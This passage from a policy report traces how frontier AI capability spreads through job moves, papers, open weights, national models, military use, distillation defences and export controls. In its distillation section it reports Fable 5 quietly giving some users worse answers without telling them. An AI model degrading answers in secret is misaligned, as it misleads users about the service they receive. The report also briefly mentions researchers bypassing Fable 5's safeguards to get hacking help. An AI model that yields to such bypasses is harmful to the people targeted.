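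They ranked companies by PageRank, which here gives a high score to a company that attracts people from other companies with high scores. They defined the core of each network as the top tenth of companies.

| | United States | Europe | Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked companies, 2022 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | Accenture, Capgemini, Airbus | Sea, Grab, GoTo |
| Core companies still in the core a year later, AI jobs | 72.6% | 66.9% | 32.0% |
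| Core companies still in the core a year later, other jobs | 90.5% | 91.0% | 79.8% |

Hiring became more concentrated over the period. The top tenth of recipients took 55.8% of AI workers who changed companies in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Li and colleagues also estimated how past hiring affects future hiring:

hiring rate ∝ k^α

Here k is the number of AI workers a company has hired so far. For the United States α was 1.046, so a company with 100 times as many past hires as another would attract new ones about 124 times as fast. In Southeast Asia, where α was 1.239, such a company would attract them about 300 times as fast. For other jobs α was slightly below 1 in all three regions.

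A few companies took a growing share, but which companies these were changed often. More than a quarter of the American core for AI jobs dropped out each year, compared with about a tenth for other jobs. Li and colleagues conclude that outsiders can still reach the centre. However, some of this turnover may be noise. There are far fewer moves from AI jobs than from other jobs, so a few hires can change a company's rank. The turnover was greatest in Southeast Asia.

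A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's score was associated with a market valuation about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce and other differences. Companies whose rank jumped sharply were later worth about 10% more than similar companies. The know-how of new staff may have caused these higher valuations, but Li and colleagues point out that good prospects attract both workers and investors. They found no clear effect on earnings.

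The larger problem in studying who spreads know-how is that companies score higher for receiving people. If ten engineers left Google for ten different companies and nobody joined Google, it would get the lowest possible score, the same as a company nobody had ever left. A researcher would have to reverse the links to find the main sources of know-how.

The study also leaves out most of the developers that matter here. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, Chinese companies are not in any of the three networks, and the data end in the year ChatGPT came out. Many of the AI jobs had little to do with frontier models, which is why Walmart and General Motors are in the American top ten. The results are better evidence about the market for AI skills in general than about how one frontier laboratory catches up with another.

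### OpenAI at the centre of the Salford map

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a report from the University of Salford in England, presents a much smaller map focused on the frontier. It connects about 60 prominent people with around 40 organisations. OpenAI had the most links, and Fletcher and Khan conclude that the intellectual lineage of nearly every important frontier model runs through OpenAI.

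They describe many individual moves, and a count of the largest groups they name gives a rough picture of who supplied whom.

| From | To | People named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 10, eight of them in the founding group |
| Google Brain | OpenAI | 7 |
| OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief | 6 |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Mistral | 3 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | 3 |

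Anthropic's methods and know-how came mainly from OpenAI. Its founders included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on OpenAI's scaling laws. Anthropic used those laws to plan its own models. Any competitor could have done the same, because OpenAI had published them, but Anthropic also had people who knew how the work had gone.

OpenAI's overall rank is less reliable because it depends on which links Fletcher and Khan chose to collect. They count jobs, research collaborations and investments together. They name eight of OpenAI's early backers, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. If each has a line on the map, OpenAI gains eight links that carried money and probably no training methods. The choice of people also matters, because a map that starts from the leaders of well-known American chatbots will contain many people who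 worked at OpenAI.

Their discussion of the map doesn't name any Chinese developers. The Business Times' *归国者*, an account of researchers who returned to China, names four senior people who joined or founded one. Wu Yonghui went from Google DeepMind to ByteDance, and Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, went to Alibaba. Yang Zhilin worked at Google Brain and Meta before founding Moonshot. Vinces Yao left OpenAI for Tencent. Adding these four would raise Google's count by three and OpenAI's by one, though four well-known cases are not a representative sample.

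Google also comes first when the links are traced back one more step. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later became its chief scientist, came from Google Brain, as did Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan themselves call Google Brain the main training ground for the people who built the frontier models from 2013 to 2022. Counting only direct links understates Google's role, because someone who went from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic adds two links to OpenAI and only one to Google.

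### When a move copies knowledge and when it takes a person away

Treating every job move as a transfer of know-how also leaves out the labour that the old employer loses. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who had led parts of the work on OpenAI's GPT-4o, joined the founding group of Thinking Machines Lab and returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, after about 15 months. Each company lost their labour when they left, but OpenAI kept the methods they had already taught their colleagues, and Thinking Machines presumably kept much of what they had taught there. A map of job moves would show the same three links in each direction, although only the first move is likely to have spread much of OpenAI's knowledge.

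Noam Shazeer's career shows how much companies will pay for the person as well as the method. He co-wrote the Transformer paper and was the lead author of Google's 2017 paper on mixtures of experts. He left in October 2021 to found Character.AI and returned to Google DeepMind in August 2024, in a deal that cost Google $2.7 billion. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers*, an opinion piece by students, points out that Google already owned most of his research and argues that it was paying for his skill. Google clearly thought that having his papers was not enough, but it paid less than $2.7 billion for Shazeer himself, because the money formally bought a licence to Character.AI's technology and other staff came with him.

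### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Few of DeepSeek's researchers appear to have spent more than a year in the United States, which is some evidence against the view that know-how spreads mostly through people trained in American laboratories. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the 223 people who wrote the company's first five main papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Only 49 had any American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent one year in the United States.

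Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after two more papers raised the number of authors to 356. The share who had spent their whole careers in China was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271 (53.5%). Eighty had an American affiliation, and most of them are now in China.

The true share with a purely Chinese career is probably higher, because some of these records almost certainly combine two or more people. OpenAlex matches papers to people largely by name, and many Chinese researchers have the same name when it is written in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions on Zegart and Johnston's list include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears as someone who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but published profiles describe a career spent in China.

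Johnston and Zegart also find that the 80 authors with American affiliations average 4,108 citations each, which they take as a sign that this group is the most accomplished. But a record that mistakenly combines several people has more citations as well as more affiliations, so these errors alone could produce the link between American affiliations and high citation counts.

The V3 paper lists as authors 148 people in research and engineering, 30 who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance. The median number of citations per author rose from 249 to 681 after R1 became famous. Much of that rise may come from the R1 paper alone, because every citation of it counts once for each of its roughly 200 authors.

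DeepSeek developed MLA and GRPO with staff who had mostly trained in China and could have learned about the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models from papers. A year at an American university may have helped some of them, but there is little sign that the company depended on former OpenAI or Google employees.

### Where the top Chinese researchers work

DeepSeek's recruitment fits a wider change. Carnegie's 2026 study traced the education and current jobs of 10,280 NeurIPS 2025 authors. It counts anyone with a first degree from a Chinese university as Chinese.

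| | 2022 conference | 2025 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates working in China | 57% | 69% |

The United States still gains far more than China from the movement of researchers between the two countries. For every American graduate working in China, 30 Chinese graduates work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, about 3,500 of the authors work in the United States, and only 34% of them took their first degree there. Of the roughly 4,100 in China, 97% are home-grown. The figures depend on authors with detailed public profiles and miss researchers at closed laboratories who no longer publish, so they may understate America's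 share of the people who build frontier models.

China's gain comes mostly from graduates who never left China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had moved to Chinese ones.

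More senior researchers have returned to China recently. Recruiters counted over 30 US-based researchers who moved there in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). That is still few compared with the thousands who never leave China.

But a few returnees can matter a great deal. Yang, Moonshot's founder, was one of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, and his company later built Kimi K3. National totals count him the same as a student with one conference paper.

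People moving the other way also bring Chinese expertise to American developers. *The Economist* found that 15% of GPT-5's contributors had a degree from a Chinese university, 凤凰网 reports. This figure reflects where they were educated and is little evidence that any particular company's methods spread, because most of them probably left China as students, before they could have learned how DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its models.

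### Where papers and careers point to different developers

Publication and career records both show that Google was the leading source of frontier AI methods and know-how until about 2022. It published the Transformer and the first large mixture-of-experts language models, and it trained many of the people who later built OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese laboratories.

In later years, DeepSeek spread more capability through papers than OpenAI did, but less through job moves. Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia took up techniques that DeepSeek published. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, while OpenAI published less and less about its methods. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can use DeepSeek's papers, in any country, whereas OpenAI's unwritten know-how has mostly gone to a few well-funded American companies that could hire its staff. Without those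 departures, Anthropic would hardly exist in its present form, so they made a larger difference than DeepSeek's GRPO or MLA techniques, although they reached fewer developers.

Some cases appear in both publication and career records. Arthur Mensch co-wrote a 2022 DeepMind paper on how mixture-of-experts models improve with size. In May 2023 he left to co-found Mistral, which released Mixtral seven months later. Mistral's rivals could read the same papers, but few had a founder who had helped write one. Mixtral would appear in a citation count as a published method reaching a rival, and in a career map as know-how that moved with an employee.

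## Usage across countries and by states

Few countries have a developer that could use a DeepSeek paper or hire a former OpenAI engineer to build a model near the frontier. The rest get advanced AI from abroad, and what they would keep if the supplier cut off access depends on how they get it. People who use ChatGPT or Claude as a service keep only the answers they have saved. A country that downloads a model's weights keeps the model permanently but still needs chips to run it. If it rents those chips from a foreign cloud company, that company can stop it from running the model. A country that trains its own model also learns how to train the next one.

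Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which draws on a June 2026 workshop, reports that few governments expect to be fully self-sufficient in AI. They are likely to seek assured access to foreign models, and to develop domestic models or modify foreign open-weight ones in case they lose that access. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 that month added to their fear that Washington has a "kill switch".

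### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. In December 2025 it served over five million developers and offered more than 300 models, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). It publishes the number of tokens each model processes, and journalists often use these counts to judge whose models are popular.

Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter within about half a year. In late November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model among the nine most used, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026). By May 2026 the top American and Chinese developers were about level, Hindustan Times reports. In June, use of American models rose by two-thirds, while use of Chinese models tripled. If the two groups were equal at the start of June,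 Chinese developers had about 64% of the groups' combined tokens by the end of the month.

The table shows two weeks in November 2026, in trillions of tokens. The figures for the later week come from etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026).

| Week | All models | Chinese models in the top nine | American models in the top nine | Everything below the top nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
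| 16 to 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |
| 23 to 29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 13.9 | 72.1 |

In the later week, the leading Chinese models processed 11.9 times as many tokens as the leading American ones. That ratio is misleading because it excludes every model below ninth place, and American use may be spread over many of those. But even if American models processed all 72 trillion of the remaining tokens, Chinese models would still be ahead by almost two to one. The lead depends heavily on one version of DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash model, which processed 100 trillion tokens, about 40% of the platform's total.

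Measuring usage in tokens favours cheap models. DeepSeek charges as little as $0.15 per million input tokens and Anthropic charges $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-A Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). At those prices, the same money buys about 27 times as many input tokens from DeepSeek. The gap between Chinese and U.S. models is much smaller in Dong-A Ilbo's count of requests, in which Chinese models had about 48% in early October and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3%.

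American models do even better when usage is measured by spending. Coding accounts for the largest share of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in second place, received 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. Customers seem to use cheap Chinese models for routine work and pay more for American ones for harder work.

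OpenRouter's figures leave out anyone who uses ChatGPT or another consumer app, buys directly from a developer or a large cloud company, or runs a model on their own servers. They also don't show where customers are. According to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, has said that Chinese models are especially common in automated work run by American companies. The figures are good evidence that developers like cheap Chinese models, but weak evidence about who supplies AI to Kenya or Brazil.

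### Adoption by country

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures by country. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, based on anonymised records of activity on its own products and adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, applied the method to 147 economies and found that use rose strongly with national income.

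In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI, up from 17.8% in the first, according to Goron, in *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3% and Ireland with 49.9%. The United States was 21st with 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Building the best models is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to use AI widely.

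On average, 28.8% of working-age people used AI in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The gap has widened to 12.6 percentage points, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025. Together with the world average, these figures imply that the South has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people and therefore, despite its lower rate of use, about two-thirds of its AI users.

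Microsoft's headline figures don't show whose models people use, but its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and low in North America, Europe, Israel and South Korea. Most of the places where DeepSeek's share is highest are ones where American companies don't sell their services or where access to foreign technology is limited. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's use in Africa to its free chatbot, which needs no credit card, and to promotion with partners such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

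These estimates are least reliable in several of the places where DeepSeek does best. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, and uses the regional average for many Sub-Saharan African countries that have too little data. Microsoft also doesn't count some newer AI services yet, and ETN reports that including them should raise China's adoption figure in particular.

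South Korea shows how much a foreign closed model can increase AI use in a country that already has good infrastructure. Its adoption rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft attributes part of the earlier growth to OpenAI's models getting better at Korean. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Government programmes and a craze for cartoon-style pictures also contributed. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so it has reason to emphasise the models' role, but South Korea also had more paying ChatGPT users than any country except the United States.

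Anthropic's data cover only Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In June 2026 Australia led 121 countries with 6.40, while Singapore scored 5.81, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. India has the second-highest total use but ranks 101st of 116 countries per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026).

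Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude per person became slightly more concentrated between November 2025 and February 2026, with the top 20 countries' share rising from 45% to 48%. Anthropic's data don't cover people's use of competitors' models, or countries such as China and Russia where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They also exclude business requests made through Amazon's or Google's cloud, because Anthropic analyses only the business traffic that customers send it directly.

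Both companies find that richer countries use AI more. Free Chinese models have removed one obstacle for poorer countries, but the gap between the global North and South still widened in Microsoft's data while DeepSeek was spreading. Model developers cannot remove some of the remaining obstacles, such as poor internet access and a shortage of people with technical training.

### National models built on imported weights

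Several governments and national champions have built models on foreign weights and presented the results as their own country's or region's AI. The imported part is usually much larger than the local part.

| Model | Made in | Imported base model | What the local developer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 (2025) | Singapore | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | Over 100 billion tokens of text in Southeast Asian languages |
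| Sahabat-AI, 9-billion-parameter version (2024) | Indonesia | Google's Gemma 2, already altered in Singapore | About 50 billion tokens, mostly for Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese |
| K2 Think (2025) | United Arab Emirates | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | Worked solutions and reinforcement learning for reasoning |
| Sarvam-M (2025) | India | Mistral Small, from France | Training for Indian languages, maths and programming |

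Sahabat-AI, from the Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat, is based on Gemma 2, which Google trained on about 8 trillion tokens. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained Gemma 2 on another 200 billion tokens in 11 languages, and GoTo and Indosat then added 50 billion. Google therefore did about 97% of the training, measured in tokens. The other 3% matters more than its size suggests because it makes the model useful to Javanese speakers, but it did not give Indonesia experience in training a large model from scratch.

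AI Singapore has changed suppliers easily, building successive versions of its SEA-LION models on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. It could reuse its own regional data and tests each time, so losing any one of these suppliers would probably have made its models somewhat worse and delayed them by a few months.

Some countries have used imported weights as a step towards training their own. In January 2026, the Emirati university behind K2 Think released a successor built on a 70-billion-parameter base model it had trained itself. The Indian startup Sarvam followed its Mistral-based model with two it trained from scratch on chips subsidised by the Indian government. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity may apply here, since teams that modify foreign models learn skills they later need to build their own.

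In 2025 South Korea's government began a competition for an independent national model and expected teams to train their own weights. The internet company Naver was eliminated in January 2026 after it emerged that its model's image-processing component used weights from Qwen. Naver had the skill to train its own, since it had trained a language model as large as GPT-3 in 2021. Reusing a good component was cheaper, and most countries have fewer resources than South Korea to train their own.

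Stanford FSI finds that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Announcements of sovereign models are therefore poor evidence that a country could do without foreign ones.

### American products built on Chinese weights

The United States has the strongest developers, but many of its companies build on Chinese models. In mid-July 2026, Chinese models processed 58% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the companies using Chinese models probably chose them for their price, since every leading American model was also available to them.

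Cursor's Composer 2, built partly on Kimi K2.5, is the best-known product made by altering a Chinese model's weights. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation that went into the finished model. If so, Cursor did a much larger share of the work on Composer 2 than the Indonesian companies did on Sahabat-AI. Cursor still avoided the expense of training a base model, which few startups could afford.

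In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions the original avoided. Perplexity trained it on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and it kept R1's reasoning ability. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

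In all these cases, a company in the leading country used a follower's model because it could download and alter the weights. Open weights also weaken the Chinese developer's position as a supplier, because any cloud company can host them. Hindustan Times found a cloud company selling DeepSeek's V4 Flash for $0.18 per million tokens when DeepSeek charged $0.28. American companies can therefore run the model on American servers, and DeepSeek can't cut them off or earn anything from their use.

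### Military and government use

A research paper on military AI shows that somebody tried a model, and a tender shows that an office wanted to buy something. Neither shows that soldiers use the technology, but people often treat papers, tenders and working systems as the same thing.

The best-known Chinese case is ChatBIT, a model described in a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some of them at institutes under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science. They built it for intelligence work and question answering, using an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and about 100,000 military dialogues, a small training set. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention that November. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to retrieve the weights. Meta replied that a single outdated model hardly mattered to a country investing so heavily in AI. There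 is no public evidence that the military ever put ChatBIT into service.

Chinese military interest has since moved to domestic models, mainly DeepSeek. In October 2025 Reuters identified a dozen military tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen. A US official had earlier counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records, but that figure included companies in the defence industry. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. A manufacturer's description is better evidence than a tender that a system exists, but it doesn't show that the army has bought the vehicle or that the model does anything important in it.

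Confirmed Chinese deployments are more ordinary. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district announced that it was using 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek for tasks such as checking documents. The following month, a military hospital in Wuhan said it had approved "R1-70B" to help doctors plan treatment. DeepSeek's only official R1 model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's outputs, so if the hospital gave the right name, a Chinese military institution was running a model that Meta had originally trained.

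The United States and its allies have more confirmed deployments, partly because they announce them. In November 2024, days after the ChatBIT story, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI introduced a version called Defense Llama for military planning and intelligence work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gave about three million staff access to a government version of Google's Gemini. The evidence for use in combat is weaker. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026, citing unnamed sources, that American forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

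Israel's armed forces used American models as a service. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that their use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen sharply after October 2023, partly to translate and search intercepted messages. Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied AI services, and in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports of mass surveillance. A January 2026 agreement with Mistral lets France's armed forces run the company's models on French infrastructure, which makes a similar withdrawal much harder.

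These cases suggest that large powers don't depend on any one foreign model for military work. Llama may have helped Chinese researchers start earlier, but they had good domestic alternatives within a year. Foreign weights probably matter more to the armed forces of countries without a strong developer. Such countries publish less about what they use, so the documented cases are a poor guide to how common military use of foreign weights is.

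### Which suppliers matter most to other countries

The leaders at the frontier probably matter most to people who use AI as a service in rich countries. DeepSeek has had little success in Europe or South Korea, and Claude use per person is highest in places such as Australia, Singapore and Switzerland. DeepSeek matters more in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where the leading American companies don't offer their services. Africa is somewhere in between, but the data there are too limited to rank the suppliers.

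Relays matter most for capability that a country can keep. The national models described above started from weights released by Alibaba, Google and Mistral, and earlier ones often started from Meta's. Of these four companies, only Google has held the ECI record among reasoning models. Anthropic's models are closed, so other countries could not keep using them if it left.

How much this matters depends on what a country needs. Stanford FSI distinguishes uses that require a frontier model from those for which a "good enough" model will do. A ministry that wants to translate forms or answer citizens' questions can use a small Qwen or Gemma model, and could switch between them. For the few tasks that need the best model, it still has to buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Some countries can offer something in return, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, but many can't.

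Open weights do not remove the need for foreign chips, so the United States keeps some control even over countries that rely on Chinese models. China could also stop releasing new models. A country that had saved Kimi K3 would still have it, but K3 was about four months behind the frontier at launch and would be about sixteen months behind a year later.

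## What happened when a source was cut off

If a developer or supplier matters to the spread of AI capabilities, others should progress more slowly after losing access to it. In 2026 American companies made it harder to train on their models' outputs, and the US government forced two Anthropic models offline and later restricted chip rentals. Some publishers of open weights also changed their policies. None of these events is a clean test of how much a source mattered. To attribute a slowdown to a cut-off, we need to know how fast the recipients would have progressed if they had kept access, and the best guide to that is a similar developer that did.

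### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government directed it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, its counterpart for vetted organisations. The order included foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

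The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform hacking tasks, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic replied that other models already available could perform the same tasks. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners. Fable 5 returned for all customers on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, as The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports.

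Customers lost two models but could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. Within 24 hours of the shutdown, China's Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and its compatriot Moonshot released a coding model, Kimi K2.7-Code, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Z.ai's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. Neither company could have trained a model in a day, so the shutdown could have affected only the timing and marketing of the releases. Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter tripled that month, but new releases and low prices would have attracted customers anyway, and Chinese models stayed ahead after Fable 5 came back.

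The shutdown is even weaker evidence about how much other developers learn from Anthropic's models. Everyone lost access at once, so there was no comparison group for most of the period. The shutdown also lasted only 19 days, much less time than a training run takes. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, six months after K2.5 and on its usual schedule, although Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 of the previous 37 days. If Moonshot used Fable's outputs, as the White House alleges, the interruption caused no visible delay.

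The order may have a longer effect on how foreign buyers see American models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that by October the administration still hadn't published its framework. A foreign company therefore can't predict which model it might lose next.

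### Defences against distillation

Anthropic had been trying to stop distillation for months before the order. In February, its methods included software that looks for suspicious patterns in requests and stricter checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*. Fable 5 went further by passing requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, and in some cases it gave a worse answer without telling the user. Developers found this hidden safeguard within hours, AI Central's *Grounded* reports. Anthropic apologised and promised to notify users, but kept the restriction. The fiercest complaints came from Western researchers, according to Constantin's *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (2026). Anthropic described stronger defences in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions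 are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Anthropic's published counts don't show whether any of this worked. In February it reported 16 million exchanges linked to distillation, and by September nearly 200 million. Distillation may have grown despite the defences, or Anthropic may have become better at spotting it. For example, if Anthropic caught a tenth of 100 million exchanges, it would report 10 million. If distillation then halved and Anthropic caught half of the remaining 50 million, it would report 25 million.

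Hiding a model's reasoning is a different kind of defence, because customers still get the answer but lose the most useful training material. OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since o1, and DeepSeek still trained R1 within a few months. But in experiments, student models did much worse when researchers removed the reasoning from their training data, and DeepSeek is now reportedly having trouble with hidden reasoning too. OpenAI has disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

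The best evidence that defences against distillation slow followers comes from anonymous sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times in November 2026. Z.ai missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, and one source said the defences were part of the reason. Another said they had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation.

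If that account is right, Google and Meta have the same role as the second relay in the five-developer network, which greatly reduced the effect of losing the first. Anthropic's defences would then protect its own models, but they would slow a follower only to the extent that the next-best teacher model is worse than Anthropic's.

GLM-5.5 might have been late anyway. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as GLM-5.4, the model Z.ai released instead, and projects of that size often run late. A person close to a delayed project may also prefer to blame the US government.

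ByteDance cut itself off in 2026, when its founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division not to distil any model that ByteDance hadn't made, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both reasons may be true, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly threatened sanctions over distillation in July, according to The Straits Times.

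ByteDance could eventually provide the comparison that is missing elsewhere. If it kept pace with Alibaba and Moonshot without training on other companies' model outputs, distillation would look much less important. But ByteDance is richer than most of its Chinese competitors, and the new rule may have changed little because the company had already banned distilling closed models in 2023.

### The rule on rented chips

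An earlier American restriction on chips mostly moved demand to other countries. In October 2023 the government barred the export of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asia instead, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

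A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close this route. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to supply or operate a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need licences too, with exceptions for some American companies.

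At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a company just under the limit would need about five months to train a similar model. The limit leaves room for experiments and fine-tuning but not for training a new flagship model. A company could rent chips at several sites, but a large training run needs chips that work together, and the rule counts the combined capacity of linked sites.

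Some developers stand to lose more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips.

Moonshot has scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, The Business Times reports, citing The Information. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to a year or more, and delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is now trying to rent more chips in Europe. Since the rule applies worldwide, renting there helps only if the amounts are small, the provider gets a licence or nobody enforces the rule.

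These effects are only forecasts so far. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November, although it could delay the model further. Some suppliers have acted early. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to the *Financial Times*. The government also maintains that such renting has been illegal since 2023, which gives nervous providers a reason to stop before the deadline.

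The rule might not last, because a provider could argue in court that the Commerce Department has exceeded its authority. The department had previously advised that its export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences against distillation to have an effect sooner than the chip rule, because they disrupt post-training, which developers repeat for each intermediate release. He expects the chip rule to matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. This division may already be out of date, because post-training is taking up a growing share of computing. SemiAnalysis estimates that it used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing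 in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers make the same shift, a shortage of chips will slow their post-training as well.

### Meta, Baidu and Alibaba change course

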